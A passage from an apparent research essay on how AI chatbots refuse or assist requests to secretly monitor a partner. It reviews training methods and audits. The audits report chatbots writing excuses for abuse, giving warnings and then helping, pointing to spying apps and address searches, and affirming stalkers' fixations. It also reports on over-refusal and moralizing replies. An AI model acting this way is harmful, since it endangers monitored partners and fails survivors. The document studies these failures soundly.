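| Safety, malicious prompts | About the same | 10 percentage points higher |
| Helpfulness, benign prompts | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Helpfulness, dual-use prompts | Slightly higher | Higher |
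| Helpfulness, malicious prompts | More than 1 point higher | Much higher |

The four-point scale accounts for some of the gain of more than a point on malicious prompts. A hard refusal scores 1, a reply that gives no direct help but educates the user about safety scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal scores 3. A model that replaced "I can't help with that" with a safety warning would therefore gain a full point. The frightened husband could get a short talk on digital privacy, which would score higher than a hard refusal even though it gave him nothing to do.

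Human reviewers' verdicts were similar to the automatic grader's. The reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote them and without OpenAI's policy to guide them. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-training replies. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-training reply more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies as safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking's reply more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's more helpful in 32%.

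The remaining mistakes were also less serious. For all three kinds of prompt, safe-completion training left a smaller share of unsafe replies at moderate or high severity rather than low or negligible. In a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, the controlled model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit acts, though Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly minor.

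It is hard to say how much of this applies to monitoring requests. The prompts did include private and sensitive data, and the policy bars models from helping to locate or disclose other people's private information. But Yuan and colleagues put only 9.8% of the prompts in the category that covers personal data, which also includes defamation and political influence. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in that category, as in the others. They report no separate results for spying on partners, relatives or employees, and the human reviewers judged only prompts about illicit behaviour.

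### Scoring the four sample replies

The formula is easier to judge when applied to the husband's question. The scores in this table are invented for illustration, and OpenAI's reward models might give different ones.

| Reply | Safety (*s*) | Helpfulness (*h*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full spying instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reply 1 ("I can't help with that") | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Reply 2 ("That is abusive") | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
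| Reply 3 ("only… if she has agreed") | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Reply 4 (reason and alternatives) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Reply 4 plus the name of a spying app | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Reply 4 scores far higher than the other three, as it should. Training a model on scores like these would tend to shift it from bare refusals toward replies more like Reply 4.

The other results are less welcome. Replies 1 and 2 tie because both are safe but not very useful, though Reply 2 might score slightly higher because it gives a weak reason. Reply 3 comes second because it seems to leave the user an option and contains no forbidden detail, even though it is the reply that shows a controlling husband what to claim.

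In the last row, the safety score treats a dangerous detail as borderline. Naming an app makes the reply more helpful to the husband, and the small safety deduction doesn't cancel that gain. With these numbers, the version with the app scores higher whenever its safety score is above about 0.78 (0.7 divided by 0.9). How well the formula protects the wife therefore depends on the policy behind it. If the policy treated naming the app as a definite violation, the safety score would be 0 and the model would gain nothing by naming it.

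### Blame, coaching and the absent person

The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe doesn't specifically penalize blaming the user. A reward model could give Reply 2 a lower score because an insult does nothing for a person's well-being, and the supervised examples are supposed to be courteous. But the paper doesn't list blame as a fault, and its printed instructions for grading helpfulness don't mention tone, so a reply could scold the husband, then offer good alternatives, and still get a high score.

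Coaching is harder to catch with this kind of reward because both scores apply to a single reply. The harm from Reply 3 appears only in the husband's next message, when he writes that his wife has agreed. Rewarding transparent refusals could make the problem worse, since a refusal that states the exact rule is about as transparent as a refusal can be.

Safe-completion training may still reduce coaching in another way. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical information about setting off fireworks in two different wordings. It answered the more neutral version in full and refused the blunter one. A user who got that refusal could have succeeded by rewording the question, even though the refusal itself revealed nothing. GPT-5 gave only general guidance in reply to the neutral version. If rewording a request doesn't change what the assistant will reveal, users can learn much less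 from a refusal. For monitoring requests, the assistant would have to withhold methods of secret monitoring whether the husband sounds jealous, frightened or businesslike.

The formula doesn't handle consent as neatly. Whether helping someone see another person's location is a violation depends partly on whether that person has agreed, and the assistant has only the user's claim, which it can't verify. The reward model could judge the arrangement the reply would help set up, accepting open sharing and rejecting secret access, but the privacy policy would have to state this rule because the formula doesn't include it.

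The reward accounts for the monitored person's interests only through the safety score. If the policy forbids spying instructions, that score discourages replies that would give them to a husband who wants to monitor his wife. The helpfulness score covers only the husband's well-being and goals, so mentioning his wife doesn't specifically raise it. Suggesting an alternative that suited him but put her at risk, such as keeping a record of her movements, would count in the reply's favour unless the policy covered that risk.

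### An explicit penalty for judgmental language

OpenAI had already built a reward that scored replies on whether they blamed the user. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks the company's policy into simple true-or-false statements about a reply. One is that the reply contains a short apology, and another is that it uses judgmental language that criticizes the user's request or values. The paper's example is "That request is reprehensible."

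Rules then rank the combinations. For a request that the model should firmly refuse, the best reply refuses without judging, a judgmental refusal is less good, and compliance is unacceptable. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a given reply. The method multiplies these estimates by weights and adds them to an ordinary helpfulness reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

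Each φ is a feature of the reply, such as the probability that it is judgmental, and each *w* is the weight for that feature. As an invented example, suppose the weight for judgmental language is −0.5 and the grader assigns a 90% probability that Reply 2 is judgmental. Reply 2 would lose 0.45 points and Reply 1 would lose almost nothing, which would break the tie between them.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights with synthetic replies, some of them deliberately judgmental, and labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The smallest grader they tried judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. On F1, here a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. F1 doesn't measure tone, so these scores don't show how much less judgmental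 the refusals became. The experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, but had no category for privacy or surveillance.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the method as part of the company's safety training since GPT-4. The ideal firm refusal under these rules is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's stock reply. GPT-4o was also far less judgmental than GPT-5 in the refusals that Li and colleagues coded. A model that gives reasons has more chances to sound judgmental than one that gives none, and other developers' models moralize too, so the change may not be due to a reward that no longer listed judgmental language as a fault.

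The two approaches could be combined. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a scale of refusal severity from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst and applies to replies that moralize or scold. Reply 2 would score 5, Reply 1 would score 3, and Reply 4 would probably score 2 because it declines but offers a useful alternative. The paper is about reducing needless refusals, but a developer could use a similar scale for justified ones.

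A rule for coaching could also be written as "The reply states a condition that the user could claim to have met," which a grader could easily check. It is true of Reply 3 and false of Reply 1. Another rule could reward a reply that mentions the absent person's position without describing the user's character. No known experiment has trained a model with rules like these, and they might have side effects. For example, a model could learn to add the same sentence about having "no say" to every refusal, including a reply to someone whose wife has just hit him.

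### Reasons without refusal statements

Training can also make a model refuse people it ought to help. Many abuse survivors ask technical questions that share words with monitoring requests, such as how to find out whether someone is tracking their phone. A model that has learned to refuse requests containing the word "tracking" may refuse to help them.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced some of these mistakes to the stock phrase that opens most refusals. They split each refusal in a training set into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, then trained models on the statement, the rationale or both. They trained each model on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. They used base versions of four small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so that earlier training in how to refuse wouldn't interfere.

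The test used harmful questions and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. After training on both parts, Llama answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a standard test of whether models refuse such questions. After training on rationales alone, it answered 71%. Mistral improved from 49% to 75%. Safety declined slightly. On one set of harmful questions, Llama's compliance rose from 2% to 6% and Mistral's from 0% to 6%, although Llama's stayed at 2% on another set.

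The rationale worked better when it named the act. Kim and Kim compared generic rationales ("this kind of behavior" is illegal) with specific ones (counterfeiting money is illegal). Llama answered 66% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on generic rationales and 80% after training on specific ones. For monitoring requests, this supports training on reasons why *secretly* monitoring another adult is wrong. A model trained on those reasons might more easily distinguish the husband's question from a survivor's question about her own phone. Kim and Kim didn't test that, and they report no separate results for privacy or surveillance.

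The replies would be a poor template for refusing the husband's request. Asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on rationales alone replied that it was "highly illegal and dangerous" and advised professional help, but never said that it was declining. That is clear enough for explosives, but a similar reply to the husband would share the main drawback of partial compliance, because he might not realize that the answer is no. The wording also moralizes, because it gives only the reason for refusing. The findings support changing what a model learns from, but the assistant should still say no in words that the user can recognize.

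The position of the refusal also made a difference. Llama answered 58% of the harmless questions when the training examples had the refusal in the middle and 60% when it came at the end. This suggests that developers might reduce some of the over-caution while keeping the explicit refusal by not always putting it first. However, an early refusal, like the one in Reply 4, is better for a frightened user.

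### Refusals based on psychological interventions

PsychoSafe was designed for the person behind the request. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, drew on brief methods that counsellors and crisis workers use, such as psychological first aid and motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change. Each refusal has four parts:

- a warm acknowledgment with a gentle refusal
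- a self-help or calming step that fits the problem
- sources of professional help, offered as options
- a short, hopeful closing

The researchers tried two ways of getting an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to reply like this. One was a long system prompt that explained the structure, asked the model to adapt it to each person, and told it never to diagnose or label anyone. The other was fine-tuning on about 7,000 requests, with replies based on only 14 handwritten examples.

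A larger AI model graded the replies to 500 requests. The system prompt raised the overall score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. The share of replies that pointed to outside help rose from 65% to 95%, and relevance to the user's situation rose from 3.90 to 4.52 on a five-point scale. With fine-tuning, almost 100% of replies pointed to outside help, but relevance fell to 3.37. The scores measure how well the replies followed the design, not whether they helped anyone. Two human raters agreed only weakly with each other about relevance and psychological quality.

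The lower relevance matters a great deal for monitoring requests. When Barmina and colleagues read the fine-tuned model's weaker replies, they found that it had applied a general crisis script to people it didn't fit. In some cases the model treated a victim or witness as someone who intended harm, and offered moral reflection instead of practical guidance. For example, a man who wanted to know when his violent wife would be home could be gently encouraged to reflect on his own controlling behaviour.

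The choice of resources could add to that mistake. For violence, a category that includes domestic abuse, the system prompt lists A Call for Change in the United States and the Respect Phoneline in Britain, both helplines for people worried about their own abusive behaviour. A controlling husband who wants to stop could use them, but they are a bad referral for someone who is afraid of him. Mu and colleagues found a similar fault in human feedback, where some annotators preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline, which was no use to people in other countries. A grader that only checks whether a reply mentions outside help would miss both mistakes.

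PsychoSafe doesn't cover privacy. Barmina and colleagues sorted the labels from existing safety tests into 17 groups, including privacy and information, and kept the five with the strongest psychological case for inclusion. They judged that privacy wasn't a clinical problem and were unsure whether it involved acute danger or vulnerable people. Partner surveillance often involves both, though their judgment may be reasonable for leaked addresses and passwords.

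The fine-tuned model also did badly outside the subjects it was trained on. It complied with none of the harmful requests on one test, but it refused only 17% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, compared with 59% for the original model. The system prompt raised refusals of those unsafe questions to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 13% to 24%. For monitoring requests, it would be better to adapt PsychoSafe's prompt than its fine-tuned model, but the adapted prompt would have to be tested to check that it didn't make the model refuse survivors.

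### Steering a model from refusal to alternatives

A developer can also change the wording while the model is writing, without retraining it. At each step, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. *ALTSTEER* adds two patterns to these numbers. The first pushes the model towards refusing, and comes from comparing its activations on harmful requests it refused with those on harmful requests it answered. The second pushes it towards explaining and suggesting alternatives, and comes from comparing explained refusals with bare ones. The researchers removed from the second pattern whatever it shared with the first.

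The push towards refusal is strongest at the start of a reply and then fades, while the push towards offering alternatives grows. The model therefore tends to begin with something like "I can't provide" and continue with "However, I can", roughly as Reply 4 does.

Llama-3.1-8B mostly gave bare refusals before training. On four sets of harmful requests, training raised the share of its replies with an explanation or alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. Qwen2.5-7B already included one in about 90% of its replies and hardly changed. Two of the four sets, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, have a privacy category, but the paper doesn't report results for it.

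The alternatives weren't always safe. With steering, 18.0% of Llama's replies that offered an alternative also revealed something that could help with the harmful goal, compared with 8.6% without steering. Steering also made alternatives three times as common, so the share of all replies with such leaks rose from about 2% to about 13%. Replies with safe alternatives increased more, from 22.4% to 61.1%, and the researchers reasonably count this as an overall improvement, though the wife might not. When they left out the push towards refusal, leaks rose to 24.9%, so opening with a clear refusal seems to make the rest of the reply safer as well as more honest.

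Steering also does little for requests that the model is inclined to grant. It is applied only when the activations already lean towards refusal, and with Llama it missed about a quarter of harmful requests. It might miss the husband's question, since models are more lenient about partners. If so, steering could fail to change a reply that warns him and then tells him how to do it.

### When a little detail is enough

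Safe-completion training is based on the assumption that a model can discuss a dangerous subject in general terms without adding much danger. This is often true in chemistry and biology. Someone who learns that a type of reaction can produce a toxic gas still needs materials, equipment, the right quantities and skill. Most of the difficulty is in the details the model withholds, and a general answer can still satisfy a student.

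Monitoring a partner takes far fewer steps. A husband who lives with his wife may know her passcode and can probably pick up her phone when she leaves it unattended. Sellers of spying apps have already done the technical work, so he may only need an assistant to name a product or the phone setting that would share her location. That answer could enable some jealous partners who are held back by a lack of skill.

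Even an overview without names can do harm. OpenAI's policy would allow a broad account of well-known methods used by car thieves, which gives a would-be thief little he can use. A similar account of how people monitor their partners would give the reader a list of things to search for. Such a list could violate OpenAI's own standard of meaningful facilitation, because it materially lowers the barrier to the harmful act. But a reward model trained on chemistry questions might score it as acceptable general information unless the privacy policy explicitly ruled it out.

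The middle mode of safe-completion training, which gives general guidance on a restricted subject, is therefore a poor fit for the husband's question, and refusal with redirection suits it much better. A developer could train a model to refuse and redirect by giving a safety score of 0, not a small deduction, to any response that offers a product, setting or method for secretly watching another adult. The same rule would have to cover apps sold for a legitimate purpose, such as child safety, when the target is a spouse, because they work the same way on a spouse's phone as on a child's.

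A rule that strict could hurt survivors if it covered the whole subject. Someone who fears that her husband is tracking her needs specific details about which settings to check and what spyware can do. The useful distinction is whose phone or account the help is for, so an assistant can explain in full detail how to secure the user's own phone without explaining how to get into anyone else's.

The two kinds of detail overlap. Instructions for finding out who can see your location also show where the setting is, and a husband could follow them on his wife's phone. But he could find the same instructions on the phone maker's website, and they help a person who is being watched much more than the person watching her. A developer that trained a model to withhold them would make the husband's task slightly harder and leave many survivors without help. If he says openly that he wants to see her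 location in secret, the assistant doesn't need to mention the setting.

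## Tests of chatbots on partner surveillance and abuse

Training results don't show how a finished chatbot responds when a husband asks for help spying on his partner. Tests of deployed chatbots can check whether the assistant helps someone who wants to control a partner, and whether it fails someone whose partner controls them. Researchers have mostly studied these two errors separately and on different models, so a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

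Little research has tested chatbots on partner surveillance or abuse. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies for *Invisible No More*, a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, and found only 12 on that subject. Half of those were about one companion chatbot, Replika.

### Requests for excuses

The largest audit is *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, by Chang Lyu and two colleagues at the University of Barcelona. On 21 December 2025, they sent 1,600 prompts to each of six AI systems. Each prompt asked for a short first-person text in which someone justifies abusing a woman through technology, the kind of text a husband might want if his wife caught him tracking her. None asked how to spy on anyone, so the audit shows whether a model will give an abuser excuses, but is only indirect evidence of whether it would give him instructions.

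Lyu and colleagues varied the woman's relationship to the user, the type of abuse, whether she had ever consented, and how strongly she had resisted. The types of abuse were sharing intimate images, tracking and monitoring, repeated sexual messages, and threats. The combinations gave 320 scenarios, each worded in five slightly different ways.

Mistral Small refused none of the 1,600 prompts, DeepSeek Chat refused 3, Qwen 3 Next 6 and Gemini 3 Flash 14. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. Lyu and colleagues counted a reply as a non-refusal if it contained a usable justification, even if it also included a warning.

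The four permissive systems may have treated the prompts as creative writing. When the researchers added an introduction that cited the European Union's directive on violence against women and described text supporting such abuse as harmful, the six systems together refused 1,918 of 1,920 prompts. The permissive models could evidently refuse these requests but didn't by default. However, the researchers didn't test the introduction on harmless requests, and it might also lead a model to refuse a survivor who wants to understand her husband's excuses.

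The refusal rates are probably close to right, though they could be slightly too high. Software trained on 192 hand-coded examples labelled about 85% of the replies, and its final test used only 24 examples. Two people then rechecked all 196 non-refusals from ChatGPT and Claude, and agreed on every one. That check rules out most cases of refusals mislabelled as non-refusals, but it could not find non-refusals that the software had labelled as refusals.

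The audit gives little information about tone. A reply would count as a refusal whether it called the user an abuser or declined courteously, so Claude's 96.6% could include many replies like Reply 2 ("I won't help you stalk your wife. That is abusive.").

### When the target is a wife

ChatGPT's and Claude's failures to refuse followed a pattern. For each relationship, the table shows how many of the 80 prompts about tracking and monitoring each chatbot failed to refuse.

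| The woman is the user's… | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ChatGPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| wife or live-in partner | 19 | 19 |
| long-term partner | 11 | 19 |
| former partner | 4 | 3 |
| date, with no settled relationship | 2 | 3 |
| stranger or slight acquaintance | 1 | 4 |

Both models justified monitoring a wife nearly a quarter of the time, which can't be seen from their overall refusal rates. Monitoring accounted for 37 of Claude's 54 lapses, and for all 11 cases in which it wrote a justification without any warning. Claude seems to have identified threats, harassment and image-based abuse as abuse more readily than it did monitoring. ChatGPT's lapses were spread more widely, with almost as many for monitoring as for repeated sexual messages.

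To isolate the effect of the relationship, Lyu and colleagues ran 300 pairs of prompts on each system, identical except that one described the woman as an intimate partner and the other as a stranger or acquaintance. Describing her as a partner multiplied non-refusals by 4.4 for ChatGPT and by 10.8 for Claude. This is good evidence that the described relationship affects whether the systems refuse. It doesn't show how often they would help someone who asked about a partner, because the pairs came mainly from scenarios that had already produced lapses and the researchers don't report the underlying counts.

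Lyu and colleagues compare this pattern to the legal system's long reluctance to intervene in the home, which the legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider called "the violence of privacy". They offer two possible causes, but their audit can't distinguish between them. Legitimate and harmful talk between partners may appear close together in training data, or the word "wife" may have associations with reconciliation and authority that "stranger" lacks.

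The chatbots also did not reliably refuse when consent was lacking. Claude failed to refuse 5.8% of prompts in which the woman had never consented, but only 0.8% of those in which she had explicitly withdrawn consent. ChatGPT failed to refuse about 11% in both cases. A refusal that mentions consent may therefore suggest a firmer rule than the model follows.

Oddly, ChatGPT lapsed on only 9 of 400 prompts in which the woman had clearly told the user to stop, but on 36 of the 400 most serious prompts, in which she had blocked him, reported him or consulted a lawyer. In 33 of those 36, she was his wife or long-term partner. ChatGPT may have treated a legal dispute as a chance for the man to tell his side of the story. Claude lapsed on only one of the 400 most serious prompts.

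These results can't show how a model would treat a manager who wants to read an employee's chats. One label in the paired test was an acquaintance from work, but the user had no authority over her. Lyu and colleagues suggest using the same paired design to study authority at work.

### Warnings followed by help

Of Claude's 54 lapses, 43 contained both a warning and a justification, as did 68 of ChatGPT's 142. Lyu and colleagues read a sample of Claude's and found that the replies typically had three steps. A reply first described the behaviour as wrong, non-consensual or possibly illegal, then recast it as a matter of communication, transparency or care between partners, and finally gave the user a justification addressed to the woman.

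These replies fail as partial help because they object to the harmful part of the request and then provide it. They are also more misleading than partial compliance, because a husband who reads the warning and then the excuse may conclude that the objection is a formality.

The second step resembles part of Reply 4, which declines to help with secret monitoring and then suggests open location sharing. That suggestion is also about transparency between partners, but it lets the wife see the arrangement and switch it off, whereas a husband who uses the excuse is still monitoring her and has only changed how he describes it. A developer reviewing a redirection should therefore ask what the absent person would know, and what she could stop, if the user followed it.

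Mentioning the monitored partner's interests doesn't protect her if the rest of the reply works against them. An automatic grader that checked only for a mention of her consent would give many of these failed replies full marks.

A chatbot's admission that its reply was harmful doesn't protect the targeted partner from later replies. When the researchers told the systems that their replies were harmful and how they should have responded, every system agreed. The researchers then sent the original prompts again in new conversations. Claude repeated 52 of its 54 lapses on the same day and all 54 a week later. ChatGPT repeated 137 of its 142 lapses on the same day and 140 a week later. This was predictable, because criticism in one conversation doesn't change the model that answers the next. The repetition also suggests that the lapses were consistent behavior rather than chance.

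### Answers to survivors

The other error is to give a frightened person bad help. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on questions from survivors. Two were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, are services for people facing partner abuse, built on Claude and GPT models respectively. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

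The researchers collected 1,183 questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier studies, and selected 193 that covered many kinds of abuse. Of these, 139 came from survivors or plausibly could have. The other 54 sounded as though an abuser might have asked them.

Two researchers rated the replies for accuracy, completeness and safety, using guidance from organizations that support survivors. They rated all 139 of GPT-4o's answers to survivors' questions and 43 from each of the other chatbots. Overall, 86% of the answers fell short on at least one criterion. GPT-4o did best on accuracy and safety, but the raters found 44% of its answers at least partly inaccurate and 54% unsafe. Ruth had the most inaccurate answers (62%) and Aimee the most unsafe ones (74%), so designing a chatbot for survivors did not reliably improve its advice.

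"Unsafe" often meant that a warning was missing. The most common omissions were warnings that survivors should avoid alerting the abuser while gathering evidence, and that changes to a phone or account could provoke him. Reply 4 might fail for the same reason, because it tells a frightened husband to keep a dated record but doesn't warn him that his wife might find it.

Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate five replies each on how confidently they could follow the advice and how difficult it would be. Most felt at least somewhat confident. Aimee, the chatbot whose advice the experts most often judged unsafe, had the highest average confidence rating, 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3. Survivors' ratings were also no higher for answers that the experts considered perfect, although there were only 22 of those. As in the experiments on refusals,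 people's reactions to a reply did not reliably reflect what it left out.

The survivors' comments are more useful for wording. Survivors called replies overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those comments were about Ruth, which opened every reply with the same list of general precautions. One of its replies ran to 692 words. Fear of retaliation by the abuser came up 72 times, and 68 participants mentioned the emotional strain of acting on the advice. Many wanted encouragement rather than a neutral tone. An assistant that declines one part of a frightened person's request should therefore choose its warnings carefully. Reply 4 is under 100 words, so it has room for a sentence about keeping the record safe, but probably not for every precaution an expert might want.

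The 54 suspicious questions are a small test of the opposite error, helping an abuser. All four chatbots sometimes gave answers that could do so. Ruth and Aimee answered about two thirds of the suspicious questions, though the researchers rated only six replies to these questions from each. For GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers introduced the user as a victim of abuse, as they did with the other questions. A controlling partner could make the same unverifiable claim. The researchers didn't send the questions without this introduction, so they can't say whether it made the models more likely to help.

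Prakash and colleagues also found that the models often recommended parental-control software as though it were always legitimate. Such software is dual-use, meaning people can also use it to spy on an adult. A model that classifies a product by its official purpose can therefore make the same mistake with both kinds of user.

Prakash and colleagues tested the same models for both errors, helping abusers and failing survivors, but used few suspicious questions. Lyu and colleagues sent many more requests that would help an abuser, and used newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but included no questions from survivors. To find out whether stricter models fail more survivors, a study would need to send many requests of both kinds to the same models and compare the wording of the replies as well as the refusal rates.

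### Requests to find or follow someone

Journalists and charities have tested requests closer to the husband's. For *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, an article on the technology news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré asked xAI's chatbot Grok about following a former partner, a classmate and several celebrities. Grok gave detailed plans, including the names of spying apps. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompt about a former partner, some of them outright, and encouraged the user to seek mental health care.

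These chatbots declined a prompt that openly mentioned stalking, so the test does not show whether they would word a refusal fairly when the user's motive is unclear.

Grok's friendliness was part of the problem. Grok called its suggestions for meeting the classmate "non-stalker ways" of running into her, which reassured the user about a plan to track her movements. When Harrison Dupré asked how to meet an athlete at his home, Grok declined, but then described the house and suggested other places to find him. Claude made much the same mistake when it followed its warnings with excuses.

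According to McGlynn and colleagues, xAI instructs Grok to "assume good intent", to refuse certain kinds of request only when harmful intent is clear, and not to moralize. The advice against accusing users calls for good faith in how a refusal is worded, but these instructions also apply it to the decision whether to refuse. If Grok has to be sure of a husband's motive before it declines, he can avoid a refusal by not mentioning that motive.

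A husband might also ask a chatbot for his wife's home address, which is dangerous if she has moved out to escape him. In *Dear Chatbots*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, Sherman (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for an address without naming anyone. All four declined. They included Gemini 3 Flash, which had refused fewer than 1% of the prompts in the Barcelona audit, so a model that readily writes excuses for abuse may still refuse to disclose personal information.

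The four refusals were worded quite differently. Meta AI's was close to Reply 1, with an emoji and an offer to change the subject. Claude gave the absent person's lack of consent as its reason, and ChatGPT mentioned both privacy and the risk to the person. Neither accused the user. These are only single replies, but they show that deployed models can mention the absent person's interests in one sentence.

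The alternatives were less successful. When Sherman asked a follow-up question, Gemini and ChatGPT both explained where to find people's addresses. Gemini named specific search services straight away, while ChatGPT described them in general terms and named some only when Sherman asked again. Both added warnings about harassment. They had refused to give an address but still helped find one, which the refusal was supposed to prevent. ChatGPT also invited the user to explain why they wanted the address.

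A safer alternative would serve the user's legitimate purpose without revealing where the person lives. ChatGPT suggested one in its first reply, offering to help write a message asking the person for their contact details. The person could then decide whether to share them, though even a polite message could frighten a woman who has left an abusive husband.

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, has also tested chatbots. Its representative Emma Pickering told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots had answered questions about stalking someone secretly, and had volunteered further ways to avoid being traced. Some cited their terms and conditions when Refuge asked directly, but gave similar information when the charity asked in a different way. Pickering didn't give a failure rate or say which chatbots did this, so her account doesn't show how often these failures happen.

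Pickering also said that Refuge's helpline has received many more enquiries as chatbots have begun to mention Refuge more often, and that many are unsuitable because chatbots don't distinguish between users who need different services. This weakens the argument that a referral does no harm because people who don't need a helpline won't call it. An assistant should still mention a service to someone who may be in danger, but it should say who the service is for. Reply 4 does this only loosely, because it gives "safety or custody" as the reason to contact either a domestic abuse service or a lawyer.

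### Stalkers who used chatbots

Court cases show how some stalkers have used chatbots. McGlynn and colleagues describe an American man convicted of stalking and harassment who had set up chatbots that posed as his victim, a former friend, and invited strangers to her home. To protect her, the company that ran the service would have had to stop him from impersonating her. A better-worded refusal of a monitoring request would not have helped, because he wasn't asking for advice.

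They also cite a *Rolling Stone* report about a man convicted of stalking many women. He used ChatGPT obsessively, and screenshots show it agreeing with his delusions about his victims. Harrison Dupré mentions a US Justice Department allegation that ChatGPT had encouraged a violent stalker, who may be the same man. McGlynn and colleagues add that Futurism has found at least ten cases in which a chatbot reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. In some, the chatbot told the user that this person had seriously wronged him.

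In these conversations, the chatbot did harm by agreeing with the user, and it may never have received a request that it should have refused. The conversations are still another reason not to treat a user's account as proven when refusing. A chatbot would make this mistake if it declined to help a husband read his wife's messages but agreed that she had betrayed him. These cases became known because something had gone badly wrong, and they don't show how often agreement leads to stalking or whether the men would have stopped if the chatbot had disagreed.

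### Developers' own tests

Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, describes an updated set of tests on tracking and surveillance. These tests run over several turns of conversation, whereas Lyu, Prakash and their colleagues mostly judged single replies. Testing several turns matters because a user can lead up to a harmful request gradually or return with a new claim after a refusal.

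Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests about as well as Sonnet 4.6 overall, but raised concerns earlier. For example, it might ask what something was for before starting to make it. This could keep a model from helping first and objecting later. For a monitoring request, though, it would be safer for the assistant to say at the start that it won't help with anything secret, because that answer doesn't depend on what the husband says about his purpose.

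The card also reports a slight increase in what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic measured this separately from the surveillance tests, so the increase may not apply to refusals of monitoring requests. But it shows that a model can become more alert to harm and a little more preachy at the same time.

Lyu and colleagues ran their audit through programming interfaces, without the companies' system prompts. Anthropic reports in a system card that the safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. People using the Claude app may therefore see fewer lapses than the audit found, but this may not hold for other companies' products built on Claude. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests on subjects its usage policy covers.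 That is encouraging for survivors, but a model can answer all of a survivor's questions and still leave out a warning she needs.

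## Which alternatives help and which can put someone at risk

Reply 4 suggests open location sharing, a dated record, saved messages, a domestic abuse service and a family lawyer. A frightened husband could act on any of these the same evening, so suggesting one without a necessary warning might harm him more than a bare refusal would. Regulators and survivors' organizations have published guidance on most of these options, but they wrote it for people whose role they knew. An assistant has to adapt it for someone who could be either the victim or the abuser.

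### Location sharing between partners

Many couples share their locations to time dinner or check that someone got home. Julie Inman Grant, speaking as Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, told reporters that partners can have "practical and safe reasons" to agree to this, according to Cyber Daily. She was more concerned about partners who expect it. In a survey of 2,046 Australian adults for eSafety's *Track, harass, repeat* (2025), 13.6% agreed that a partner could reasonably expect to track you whenever they wanted, and 23.3% agreed that a partner could reasonably expect your passwords. The survey measured attitudes, and some couples who share passwords may do so for convenience. But the answers suggest that some husbands would treat Reply 4's suggestion as support for a demand.

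A wife really consents to sharing her location if she knows what her husband can see and can refuse or stop without being punished. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies similar tests to employees. Its *Data protection and monitoring workers* requires that workers have a genuine choice and can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, without detriment. For example, an employer can rely on consent for biometric sign-in if workers who decline get a workable alternative, such as a PIN, and lose nothing by it.

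Under coercive control, the wife may know about the tracking, have agreed to it and be able to turn it off, and still not be free to stop it. Her husband will notice when her location disappears and will want to know why. myPlan's *Am I Being Tracked & Monitored?* warns that abusive partners often use manipulation to get access to someone's devices. eSafety's advice about young people's relationships describes demands for constant location sharing as a means of control that partners present as care. Making the sharing mutual doesn't solve this, because a man who spends all day at the office gives up very little by sharing his location with a wife whose every trip he questions.

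An assistant can mention the marks of consent without lecturing by describing how the arrangement works. In Reply 4, the assistant explains that both partners see the sharing and either can switch it off. That covers knowledge and the technical ability to stop, but not the freedom to refuse. The assistant could add "and it's fine if one of you would rather not", which doesn't accuse either partner because it applies to both. If the husband showed his wife the reply to persuade her, she could point to that sentence, though it wouldn't protect her if he punishes her for refusing.

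### Talking about the suspicion

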